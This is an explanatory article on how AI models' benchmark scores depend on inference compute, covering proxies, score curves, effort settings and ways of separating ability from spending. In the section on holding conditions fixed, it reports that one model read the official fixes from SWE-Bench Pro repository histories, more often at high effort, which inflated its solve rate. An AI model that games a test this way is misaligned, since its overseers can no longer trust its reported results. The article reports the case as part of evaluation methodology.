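# Comparing AI models when they use different amounts of inference compute

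## Inference compute, its proxies and the score curve

Inference compute is the computation that a trained AI model uses while it answers a question or works on a task. It is separate from training compute, which the developer uses to produce the model. Developers and independent testers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. On many benchmarks, the score now depends on how much inference compute the model used, and a model may fail a problem when given ten seconds but solve it when given an hour. When two models' scores differ, the higher-scoring model may be more capable, or it may just have used more inference compute.

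Outsiders can seldom measure inference compute directly, so they use compute proxies such as tokens, dollars, seconds or number of attempts. Each proxy corresponds only loosely to the actual computation, and a comparison that holds under one proxy can fail under another.

### How a language model spends computation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so the same paragraph can have different token counts in two models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) divides inference into two stages. During prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for them. During decoding, it generates output tokens one at a time, each based on all the tokens before it.

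Du, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does a Token Cost?* that a model spends the same amount of computation on every token it generates, however hard the token is. A model therefore spends more computation on a hard problem mainly by generating more tokens, which is why token counts can be used as a proxy for inference compute at all.

A rule of thumb gives the amount. Every weight in use (a weight, or parameter, is one of the numbers that training sets) contributes one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with *N* active parameters that processes *T* tokens thus performs about

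operations ≈ 2 × *N* × *T*.

The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). The word "active" matters because many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for any one token. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) applies the rule to a typical request of 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 response tokens, on a model with 100 billion active parameters. At two operations per active parameter per token, the request takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 6,000, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵, operations. A model with 10 billion active parameters would process the same request with a tenth of the computation. The rule omits the extra computation that long contexts require, and adding it is one of several corrections that matter when testers convert one proxy into another.

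An operation count also doesn't show how much of the computation the answer needed. Du and colleagues gave a model with half a billion parameters the text that a 72-billion-parameter model had written so far, and had it predict the next token. On three mathematics and coding benchmarks, its prediction matched the large model's token 92 to 95% of the time. But when the small model wrote whole answers from the prompt, it scored 54 percentage points lower than the large model.

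Much of what a current model writes never reaches the user. Reasoning models work through a problem in reasoning tokens, which they produce before and sometimes between the parts of the visible answer. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a problem can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. OpenAI hides their text, reports their number and bills them as output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has returned a summary of the reasoning while charging for the full version, according to its 2025 documentation page *Extended thinking*. Two answers that look equally long can therefore take very different amounts of computation.

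On longer tasks, a model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, manages what stays in its context and decides when it stops. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran a large set of tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). On some benchmarks, their scaffold let models run commands and Python code. It replaced older parts of a run with a summary once the context passed 130,000 tokens, and it allowed up to 999 submitted answers per run. When only one submission was allowed, the same models scored lower on all five benchmarks where the team measured the difference. A test therefore measures a configuration, which is a model together with its effort setting, scaffold, tools and limits.

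### Why more computation can raise a score

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, distinguish three ways of spending more:

- A model can extend a single line of reasoning, which gives it room to check a step, find a mistake and try something else.
- It can produce several complete answers, from which a vote or a scoring program picks one.
- It can search among unfinished answers, dropping weak beginnings and continuing the promising ones.

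Repeated attempts raise the chance of getting at least one correct answer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.2, at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Choosing a correct answer from the ten still requires a way to identify it. Unit tests can do this for code, but many other tasks have no such check.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports how o1, the company's first reasoning model, scored on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. The model averaged 74% with one answer per problem, 83% with the most common of 64 answers, and 93% with the answer that a learned scoring function ranked highest among 1,000. The 19-point gain came without any change to the model's weights.

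More computation can also lower a score. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 answers to each of 120 competition mathematics problems from each of 20 model configurations. The median share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 56% with one draw to 82% with 80. They also tried a plausible selection rule on the model that scored best with a single answer, submitting the answer whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average. Accuracy under this rule fell from 76% to 66% as the pool grew to 80 answers, even though the larger pool was more likely to contain a correct one.

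Comparing models became a pressing problem after OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. A single score per model did less harm before then, when every model used little inference compute. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown recalls in *RL for LLMs*, a set of 2026 lecture slides, that a ChatGPT query cost less than a cent before o1. He says that o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes and OpenAI's mathematical olympiad model for hours, and that scaffolds now keep models working for days or weeks. AISI and the security company Irregular found that, since November 2025, new models had made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times the usual test settings in cybersecurity.

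### The proxies

| Proxy | Who can observe it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The user, from the vendor's count, including hidden reasoning tokens | Computation per token, which depends on active parameters and context length; differences between tokenizers |
| Dollars | The user, from the bill; only the vendor knows its own cost | Profit margins, discounts and price changes that have no link to computation |
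| Wall-clock time | Anyone with a clock | Number and type of chips, other users' load, time spent waiting for tools |
| Attempts or turns | The tester, who sets or counts them | Length of each attempt or turn; the cost of choosing among answers |
| Effort setting | The user, who selects it | Any quantity: it is a label such as "low" or "high", and its meaning varies by model |
| Estimated arithmetic operations | The developer; outsiders only where the model's design is public | Memory traffic, idle chips and, in the simple rule, the cost of long contexts |

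Anyone reporting a token count should state which tokens it includes. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning tokens toward a model's budget, but exclude tokens used by the separate model that grades some of the answers. Others count only output tokens, which can give a far smaller figure when the model reads long files. Many published tests set no token limit. The limits that McFadyen and colleagues collected include 3.3 hours of running time for TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and 250 turns for SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. In each turn, the model writes something, often a tool call, and receives the result.

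A faster answer can cost more even when the model and the number of tokens stay the same. A provider can spread a model over more chips so that each user's answer arrives sooner, but the chips then spend more of their time passing data to one another. Erdil (2025) analyzes this trade-off in *Inference Economics of Language Models*. In a simplified version of his analysis, serving a large model at its fastest possible speed takes about three times as many chip-seconds per token as serving it at the lowest cost, although the number of operations barely changes.

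The effort setting is the loosest of the proxies. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort*, current in November 2026, describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" and warns that a given level does not produce the same amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Claude Sonnet 5. The default level also differs between models, with Claude Opus 5 set to high and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium. Two models tested at "high" may therefore use very different amounts of compute.

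The estimated number of operations is the closest proxy for compute, but calculating it requires the number of active parameters. Epoch AI notes that outsiders know little about the architecture of the leading closed models. For those models, the operation count has to be calculated from a token count and a guess at the number of active parameters.

### Score curves, budgets and spending

A score curve gives a model's score as a function of how much inference compute it uses. In a July 2026 note, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, writes this score as *s*(*x*), where *x* is the amount used and can be measured in money, tokens or time. An ordinary benchmark result is one point on this curve.

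McFadyen and colleagues build such curves from long runs. For each run, they record the token count at which the model first reached its best score. They score the run as zero before that point and at its best score from then on, then average over all runs to get the curve. Suppose a model attempts a task five times, solving it in three runs, after 20,000, 50,000 and 300,000 tokens, and failing in the other two. The curve rises to 20% at 20,000 tokens, 40% at 50,000 and 60% at 300,000.

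These curves cannot fall, because a run keeps its credit for a right answer even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When the team counted only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. A curve that tracks the answer a user would receive can fall, as the curve for the selection rule did in the study by Hariri and colleagues.

Many curves flatten into a plateau, where more compute no longer raises the score noticeably. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested plateaued within 16,000 tokens. On a suite of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* stresses that if a curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

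The horizontal axis can show either a model's budget, which is the most it may use on a task, or the amount it actually used. Suppose two models each have a cap of 100,000 tokens per task. Model A uses 8,000 tokens on average and scores 60%, while Model B uses 90,000, more than eleven times as many, and scores 66%. This result supports the claim that B scores higher under a cap of 100,000 tokens, but not that B scores higher for the same number of tokens used, because A wasn't tested using 90,000 tokens or B using 8,000.

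The two models would also react differently to a new cap. A limit of 50,000 tokens would probably leave A's score unchanged but cut B off in the middle of many tasks. A limit of a million might change nothing for A, which stops on its own long before that. Real systems behave in both ways. Anthropic's 2025 documentation notes that Claude may not use its whole thinking budget, especially above 32,000 tokens. OpenAI warns that a model can be truncated (cut off at its limit) while still reasoning, so the user pays but receives no visible answer. In one set of mathematics tests by Hariri and colleagues, 16% of the high-effort responses from an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, reached a cap of 81,920 tokens, while none of its low-effort responses did.

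### Three meanings of "more capable"

Calling one model more capable than another can mean that it scores higher at a given compute budget, has a higher maximum score, or needs less compute to reach the same score. Two invented models show how much these three comparisons can differ. For simplicity, each model uses its whole budget.

| Model | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
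| P | 40% | 55% | 56% |
| Q | 25% | 55% | 75% |

P is the more capable model at 10,000 tokens, the two tie at 100,000, and Q leads by 19 points at a million. Q has the higher maximum score, which could be well above 75% because its curve may still be rising. P needs 10,000 tokens to score 40%, and Q needs more. P does not reach 70% within the range tested.

All three meanings can be read from the same pair of curves. METR writes the first as *s*(*x*), the score at a fixed expenditure *x*, the second as the score at the plateau, and the third as *s*⁻¹, the least expenditure that reaches a target score. The second can't be read if a curve never levels off, and the third can't be read if a model never reaches the target. METR and others have built more formal metrics on whole curves. Models can improve in one sense without improving in another. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models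 could solve a larger share of the tasks on all six benchmarks they analysed in this way. Only four of the benchmarks showed newer models using clearly fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve.

A comparison is valid when the conditions held equal match the claim. A company choosing a model for customer support cares about cost per resolved request, so it should compare configurations at equal dollars and can ignore token counts. A developer whose service must reply within two seconds should compare them at equal time. A researcher who wants to credit a gain to the model itself has to keep the scaffold, tools, prompts and retry rules the same, and also choose which proxy to hold equal. Fixing the number of attempts would not be enough, because one model's attempts may run ten times as long as another's.

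Claims about risk also depend on the inference budget. Brown observes that safety evaluations, which test whether a model could contribute to catastrophic harm, typically run on less than $100 of inference, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million. Models ranked by a test at $100 each may rank differently at $10 million.

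## Comparing one model with itself at different budgets

The simplest comparison is to test one model twice, first with a small budget and then with a larger one. Both runs use the same weights, tokenizer and price list, and can use the same hardware. This removes most of the reasons compute proxies might disagree, so the tester can usually rank the runs by compute without a conversion factor.

Take a single answer to a fixed prompt. The model reads *R* tokens and writes *W* tokens, at prices *a* and *b* per token and a speed of *v* written tokens per second. Leaving out the short time it takes to read the prompt,

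cost = *a* × *R* + *b* × *W*

operations ≈ 2 × *N* × (*R* + *W*)

time ≈ *W* / *v*

Only *W* differs between the two runs, and price, time and operations all rise with it. Suppose the prompt has 5,000 tokens, one answer has 2,000 and another has 20,000, and the vendor charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The longer answer costs 21 cents instead of 3, which is seven times as much. It takes ten times as long but only 3.6 times as many operations. All three proxies put the runs in the same order, but the ratio between the runs depends on the proxy. A claim such as "five more points for ten times the compute" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the proxy, even when a model is compared with itself.

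### Where the proxies separate within one model

On longer tasks, the amount the model reads is no longer constant, because the scaffold sends the model the history of the run so far at each turn. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens to that history, the model reads 110,000 tokens over ten turns and 420,000 over twenty, nearly four times as many. Vendors often charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, which reduces the added cost.

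Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models, changing only the effort setting. On the SWE-Bench Pro software repairs that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, the average run grew from 14.7 model calls at low effort to 28.4 at extra-high, and its cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The part of that cost charged for input rose from $0.17 to $0.60.

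Ranking two runs by reasoning tokens can give the opposite order from ranking them by dollars. With reasoning switched off, the smaller GPT-5.6-luna wrote no reasoning tokens, but it took an average of 21.5 calls to solve tasks that it solved in 5.4 calls at low effort, and it cost 4.58 times as much.

Token count can also be a poor guide to running time. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that once a model calls tools, its running time includes the time those tools take. A model can wait an hour for a program to finish without generating any tokens. Ten attempts run in parallel use as many tokens as the same ten run in sequence, but take about a tenth of the time. A tester can check for these differences by recording total tokens, dollars and seconds for every run. If all three measures put the runs in the same order, the choice of proxy doesn't affect the ranking.

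### What else has to stay the same

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) has a compact notation for what a test measures:

*A*(*M*, *π*; *D*, *I*, *E*, *H*, *B*)

The expected success rate of a model *M* under a protocol *π* depends on the tasks *D*, the information *I* that the model can see, the environment *E* it works in, the scaffold *H* and the budget *B*. A clean comparison of budgets changes only *B*.

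| What to hold fixed | How a change spoils the comparison |
|---|---|
| Model version | A vendor may update the model behind a name, so the later test runs different weights |
| Tasks | Easier tasks in the high-budget test look like a gain from compute, and harder ones hide a gain |
| Prompt | An added instruction to think carefully can raise both spending and score at the same setting |
| Scaffold, tools and environment | A web search tool in only one of the tests supplies answers that the extra tokens did not |
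| Other limits | A turn, time or cost limit may stop the run before it reaches the larger token budget |
| Retries | With one submission at the small budget and five at the large one, extra guesses pass for longer work |
| Feedback | Telling the model that its answer is wrong gives it information as well as time |
| Price date | If the vendor halves its prices between tests, the same dollars buy twice the tokens |

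A test environment can favour one budget even when it is identical for both. The SWE-Bench Pro environments contained each program's past revisions, including the official fix that the model was supposed to write. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol read the fix on 16% of 44 tasks at low effort and on 75% at extra-high effort. Its solve rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3% between those settings. When they removed the revision history, restricted network access and reran the tasks, the model solved 59.1% at both settings. With only 44 tasks, each of the new figures has a 95% interval of roughly 44 to 72%, so a modest real gain is still possible.

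A second limit can distort the result. Under the SWE-Bench Pro scoring rule that Sun and colleagues followed, a correct repair counts as a failure if the run costs more than $5. This mostly penalises high-effort runs. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* avoids the problem by raising the limits on model calls, tool calls and clock time by the same factor as the token budget. It also reports the tokens and dollars that the model used.

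### AISI's budget sweep

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI provide the broadest evidence on how a fixed model's score changes with its budget. They tested three Claude Opus models from Anthropic (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three GPT models from OpenAI (5, 5.2 and 5.4). They used TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro, HealthBench, FrontierMath (a set of expert-level mathematics problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions.

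All six models used the same scaffold and prompts, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. The team ran each model on each task ten times. In five of the runs, the model received feedback after each submission on whether its answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other five, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. With 398 tasks, the design comes to 23,880 runs.

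The team gave every run the benchmark's full budget, between 5 million and 30 million tokens, rather than starting new runs for each budget. It read the scores at smaller budgets off the score curve, which counts a run's best score from the token count at which the model first reached it.

The table shows how much the curve rose between the budget that published tests usually allow and the budget in this study, averaged over the six models and both feedback conditions. Where published budgets span a range, the table uses the upper end. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

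| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

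TerminalBench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but that is a steep gain for a budget that grew by a factor of only 1.4. HealthBench scores barely rose with a budget 625 times as large. Models differed widely around the averages for FrontierMath and HLE, with spreads of about 11 and 10 points. FrontierMath is also the smallest set, and its public problems may have been in the newer models' training data.

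To decide whether a curve had reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues took the gain over the last doubling of the budget and converted it to a rate per tenfold increase:

*g* = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here *y* is the score and "cap" is the full budget. They called growth weak if *g* was below one percentage point, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and none was still improving on HealthBench. Results on the other three benchmarks were mixed.

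The threshold is strict for samples of this size. One model's FrontierMath curve under one feedback condition averages 60 runs, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and puts the curve over the threshold. On HLE and SWE-Bench Pro, two late successes among 500 runs are enough. The rule is useful for spotting curves that are clearly flat or rising, but a curve near the threshold could fall on either side by chance.

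AISI's blog post on the same research reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%, which seems to contradict the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points mainly because the starting budgets differ. The blog post gives the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens, whereas the paper starts at 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, after most of the rise. Those two starting budgets are estimates. The published tests limit hours or turns, so the team counted how many tokens its own runs had used when they reached those limits. Both results can be true of the same curves, so a stated gain means little without its starting and ending budgets.

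The paper also draws on earlier cybersecurity tests that AISI ran under a similar protocol with feedback. One of them, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI expects would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. On shorter hacking tasks, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Around 8% of the tasks took between 10 million and 50 million tokens to solve.

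A run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. The same post discusses the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high under a very low limit because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens go mostly into runs that have already gone wrong. A model's cost per success can therefore be lowest at a budget well below the one at which it scores highest.

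### Retries, feedback and parallel attempts

Two tests can allow the same number of tokens but let the model use them differently. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much their models gained from being able to submit more than once. They also reanalysed the runs to compare one long attempt with several short ones. They divided a total budget *B* among *k* independent runs of *B*/*k* tokens each, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it.

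| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting (points) | One run with the whole budget | Ten runs with a tenth each | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| HLE | 17.3 | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |

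Feedback mattered most on HLE. Resubmitting added 25.2 points there when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmitting added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. The other three benchmarks showed no significant effect of feedback on whether a run eventually succeeded. The HLE result with feedback has limited practical relevance, because someone who asks a model a hard academic question usually can't tell it whether its answers are right. Feedback is more realistic for software, where a user can run tests.

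The team stopped a run when a separate model judged at least three consecutive submissions to be equivalent. This rule ended between 92% and 100% of the runs without feedback on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where a third of them used up their token budget. A larger budget would not have changed the runs that the rule ended, so some of the flatness in the curves may come from the rule rather than from the model's limits.

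The stopping rule also affects the comparison between one run and ten. On HLE, a single run with a budget of 5 million tokens usually stopped before using all of it because the model was repeating itself. Ten runs with budgets of 500,000 tokens could each continue until the same thing happened. The total budgets were equal, but the ten runs may well have used more tokens, so the 19-point difference doesn't show that ten short attempts are better than one long one that uses the same number of tokens.

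Part of the 28-point gain on HealthBench could also come from grading errors. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded both HealthBench and HLE, and McFadyen and colleagues checked its marks against those of two stronger models. On HLE, it accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers. On HealthBench, where scores run roughly from 0 to 1, the differences between its marks and those of the stronger graders had a standard deviation of 0.24, and its marks were higher about as often as they were lower. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out. They do in an average, but this result depends on the best of ten attempts, so a mark that is too high can turn a failure into a success, while one that is too low often makes no difference.

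On the three benchmarks where the model works in a persistent environment, splitting the budget helped only when the total was close to the full budget. A tenth of a small budget is too little to finish a repair or a long calculation. The newest models tended to gain least from splitting.

Compute can also vary by task. Sun and colleagues ran each task at a model's lowest reasoning effort and repeated it at the highest only if an external check rejected the result. On TerminalBench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 88.6% of tasks this way, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest tested effort, and it cost 17.4% less. Part of the gain comes from having a second attempt, and the method requires a reliable check. METR therefore treats a fixed budget for every task and an average budget, with spending that varies by difficulty, as two different measurements.

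### Effort settings and Moon's paired test

Many testers vary the effort setting instead of a token limit. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the model receives the setting as part of its input and has been trained how to behave at each level. The weights are the same at every level. In the article's example, high effort produces about seven times as many tokens as the lower setting.

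Raising a model's effort setting usually raises both its cost and its score. Sun and colleagues found that, on TerminalBench tasks a model solved at every setting, extra-high effort cost 2.5 times as much as low effort for GPT-5.6-sol and 3.0 times as much for Claude Sonnet 5. On the 2026 AIME, Sonnet 5 scored 72.3% at low effort and 96.7% at high effort. The exceptions mostly involve switching reasoning off, as with GPT-5.6-luna. Sonnet 5 scored 79.7% without reasoning, higher than at low effort, although the 95% intervals overlap.

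A model that solves more problems with a larger budget can still fail some that it solved with a smaller one. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, an open-weight model called Inkling solved 16 more questions overall at medium effort than at low effort, but it failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low effort. Some of these reversals are due to chance. When Sun and colleagues repeated a set of software tasks four times, reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce.

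Effort labels have no common scale across vendors, partly because developers create the levels in different ways. The open-weight model gpt-oss learned to respond to effort keywords in its instructions. Qwen3 enforces a thinking budget by interrupting the reasoning, and Kimi K3's training penalised it for exceeding token budgets.

Default effort levels differ too. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) surveyed them in July 2026. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models defaulted to medium effort, while Anthropic's documentation listed high as the default for Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no effort control. Moon confirmed OpenAI's default with test requests, since the responses include the level used, but relied on the documentation for the Claude defaults. A comparison "at default settings" that month would therefore have compared the GPT-5.6 models at medium effort with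 those three Claude models at high effort.

Moon also ran a paired test on Sonnet 5, using two versions of the request. One set effort to high and the other omitted the setting. Moon sent each version five times for each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems, for a total of 150 calls per version. To calculate 95% intervals, Moon resampled whole problems, keeping the five calls on each together, because repeated calls on one problem aren't new problems.

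| Measure | High effort requested | Setting left out | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per call | $0.0803 | $0.0700 | +$0.0103 (+$0.0020 to +$0.0197) |
| Correct answers | 139 of 150 | 137 of 150 | +1.3 points (−2.7 to +4.7) |

In Moon's test, the runs that requested high effort cost 15% more than those that left the setting out, with no clear gain in accuracy. High effort is Sonnet 5's default, and Anthropic says requesting the default has exactly the same effect as leaving the setting out. If that is correct, Moon compared a configuration with itself. The test does not show whether high effort is better than low.

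Chance could have produced the cost difference even though its interval excludes zero. The median costs were almost identical, at 4.17 and 4.09 cents, so the difference in averages came from a few expensive calls. On problem 11, one call that requested high effort cost 39 cents and gave the right answer, while all five calls without the setting gave the same wrong answer for less than a tenth of a cent each. That one call accounts for about a quarter of the cost difference and one of the two extra correct answers. The order of the requests could also have caused the difference, because Moon always sent the high-effort request of each pair first, and so could an undocumented difference between the two kinds of request.

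The result is most useful as a measure of noise. If two batches of 150 calls at the same documented setting can differ by 15% in average cost, a difference of that size between two budgets is weak evidence that the budget caused it. The interval for accuracy also includes gains of up to 4.7 points, which some buyers would pay for. Testing more problems would narrow the interval, and randomizing the order of the requests would remove the effect of their sequence.

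### Cutting a long run short or announcing the budget

AISI made its score curves by cutting long runs at many points after they had finished. A tester could instead start separate runs with budgets of 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens and tell the model its budget each time. METR notes that the two methods are comparable only if each step of a run depends on the earlier steps and not on expectations about what comes next. People plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and a model that knows its budget may do the same.

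Hariri and colleagues write 𝒜_*B* for a procedure with total budget *B*, and *bₜ* for the budget left at step *t*. If *bₜ* doesn't affect what the model or its scaffold does, the first 100,000 tokens of a long run are a fair substitute for a separate run of that length. Otherwise, the two procedures can differ from the first step.

Suppose a model has to repair a fault in a large program. If it has 10 million tokens, it might spend the first 200,000 reading the code, then write a careful repair and test it. This run would score zero if it were cut off at 100,000 tokens. If the same model is told it has only 100,000 tokens, it might search for the error message, change the most likely line and succeed on some such tasks. The curve from the long run would understate what the model can do on a small budget. The curve could also overstate the model's performance if knowing that its budget is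 small makes the model rush or give up on a task it would have solved in time. METR considers it unclear how large the effect is in practice.

Some evidence suggests that telling a model its remaining budget helps. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), models made better use of larger budgets when they received a count of their remaining tool calls. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a similar feature for several Claude models. The model receives a running countdown of its tokens, including those for thinking and tool results, and uses it to prioritize its work and choose when to finish. The budget is advisory, so a tester who wants a hard limit has to add one.

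Testing each budget in separate runs need not use many more tokens. Runs of 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens add up to 11.1 million, 11% more than the longest run alone. Separate runs do make the comparison between budgets noisier, because each budget has its own lucky and unlucky runs, while the points on a curve from long runs all come from the same runs. If a developer plans to give a model 100,000 tokens and tell it so, separate runs match the planned use. The score at 100,000 tokens in a longer run measures how far the model had got while it still had millions of tokens left.

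## How a ranking of two models mixes ability with spending

When a tester runs one model at two budgets and keeps everything else fixed, the budget explains the difference in score. A leaderboard compares different models, which often used different amounts of compute. A short calculation separates the effects of model and compute, but it needs at least one score that a leaderboard with one result per model doesn't include.

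### Splitting a reported gap

Suppose a tester runs models A and B on the same tasks, with the same scaffold, at three budgets, and each model uses its whole budget. The scores are invented.

| Model | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| B | 45% | 52% | 59% |

A leaderboard lists A at 60%, from its runs with 100 million tokens, and B at 45%, from its runs with 1 million. A leads by 15 points. Write *x_A* and *x_B* for the amounts the two models used. Adding and subtracting B's score at A's budget splits the gap into two parts:

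*s_A*(*x_A*) − *s_B*(*x_B*) = [*s_A*(*x_A*) − *s_B*(*x_A*)] + [*s_B*(*x_A*) − *s_B*(*x_B*)]

The left bracket, the ability part, compares the two models at the same budget. The right bracket, the spending part, compares B with itself at two budgets. The ability part is 60 − 59 = 1 point and the spending part is 59 − 45 = 14 points, so almost all of A's lead comes from its larger budget.

The tester could just as well compare the models at B's budget, by adding and subtracting A's score there:

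*s_A*(*x_A*) − *s_B*(*x_B*) = [*s_A*(*x_B*) − *s_B*(*x_B*)] + [*s_A*(*x_A*) − *s_A*(*x_B*)]

Now the ability part is 40 − 45 = −5 points and the spending part is 60 − 40 = 20 points. A looks like the weaker model, but its extra tokens raise its score enough to put it ahead. A comparison at 10 million tokens gives a third answer.

| Common budget | Ability part | Spending part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
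| 1 million tokens | −5 | 20 | 15 |
| 10 million tokens | −2 | 17 | 15 |
| 100 million tokens | 1 | 14 | 15 |

All three rows are correct. The ability part differs by 6 points between the top and bottom rows because the extra 99 million tokens add 20 points to A's score and only 14 to B's. The two formulas agree only when both models gain the same amount from the extra tokens. Otherwise, the part of the gap due to ability depends on the budget at which the models are compared.

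The leaderboard's two numbers aren't enough to calculate either formula. Comparing the models at 100 million tokens requires new, expensive runs of B. Comparing them at 1 million requires A's score at that point, which the tester can often read from the records of A's long runs. However, A might have worked differently if it had been told its budget was small.

If extra compute never lowers either model's score, the two published scores limit how far A could lead B at equal compute. At any shared budget from 1 million to 100 million tokens, A would score at most 60% and B at least 45%, so A's lead could not exceed 15 points. In general, when the higher-scoring model also used more compute, its lead at any shared budget between the two amounts used is at most the published gap.

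The bound reverses when the higher-scoring model used less compute. If A had scored 60% with 1 million tokens and B 45% with 100 million, A would lead by at least 15 points at every token count in between. A reader who knows the scores and which model used more compute can therefore rank some pairs of models without seeing either curve.

### Why crossing curves leave no single ranking

In the example, B leads at 1 million and 10 million tokens, and A leads at 100 million. If both scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget between 10 million and 100 million tokens, the curves cross at about 46 million. A is better than B only above that budget. More test tasks would locate the crossing more precisely, but the ranking would still depend on the budget.

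In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) describe a benchmark's ranking as a set of orderings, one for each budget. They tested four open-weight models on three benchmarks, and the leading model changed with the budget on all three.

Averaging scores over budgets produces a single ranking, but the order depends on the weights. With equal weights on the three budgets, B averages 52% and A averages 50%. A can rank above B only if the largest budget gets more than two-thirds of the weight. That weighting might suit a laboratory that runs models for days on research problems, but it would make little sense for a company that answers customers' emails.

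When the curves don't cross, one model leads at every budget tested, so the ranking doesn't depend on which of those budgets is used. The size of the lead can still vary a great deal, and the curves may cross at an untested budget.

### Is spending a confounder or part of the model?

A confounder is an outside factor that differs between the groups being compared and also affects the result. If one school gives its pupils two hours for an exam and another gives them one, the extra hour confounds a comparison of the teaching. But if all the pupils have two hours and only one school has taught them to stay and check their work, the extra time they spend is part of what the teaching achieved. Adjusting for it would hide a real difference.

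The leaderboard entries for A and B could have arisen in two ways. The tester may have allowed A 100 million tokens and B only 1 million, in which case the part of the gap due to token use reflects the tester's decision. Or both models may have had a limit of 100 million, and B submitted its answers after 1 million and stopped. In that case B lost 14 points by stopping early, and it would lose them again for anyone who ran it the same way.

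A model's rank can depend on the limit a tester sets on tokens, turns or time. *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, a newsletter article about GPT-5.6-sol, objects to one such limit. On the chart it discusses, GPT-5.5's curve begins to flatten shortly after 100,000 output tokens, while GPT-5.6-sol's is still rising steeply where the test ends. The article argues that a larger budget would have let GPT-5.6-sol match or pass Anthropic's Mythos 5. That is an extrapolation, since the chart has no runs beyond the limit.

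A model's tendency to reason at length, by contrast, comes from training. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process strengthens whatever led to good ones. Brown points to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open-weight reasoning model that became more accurate during this training but also wrote longer responses, and so used more compute.

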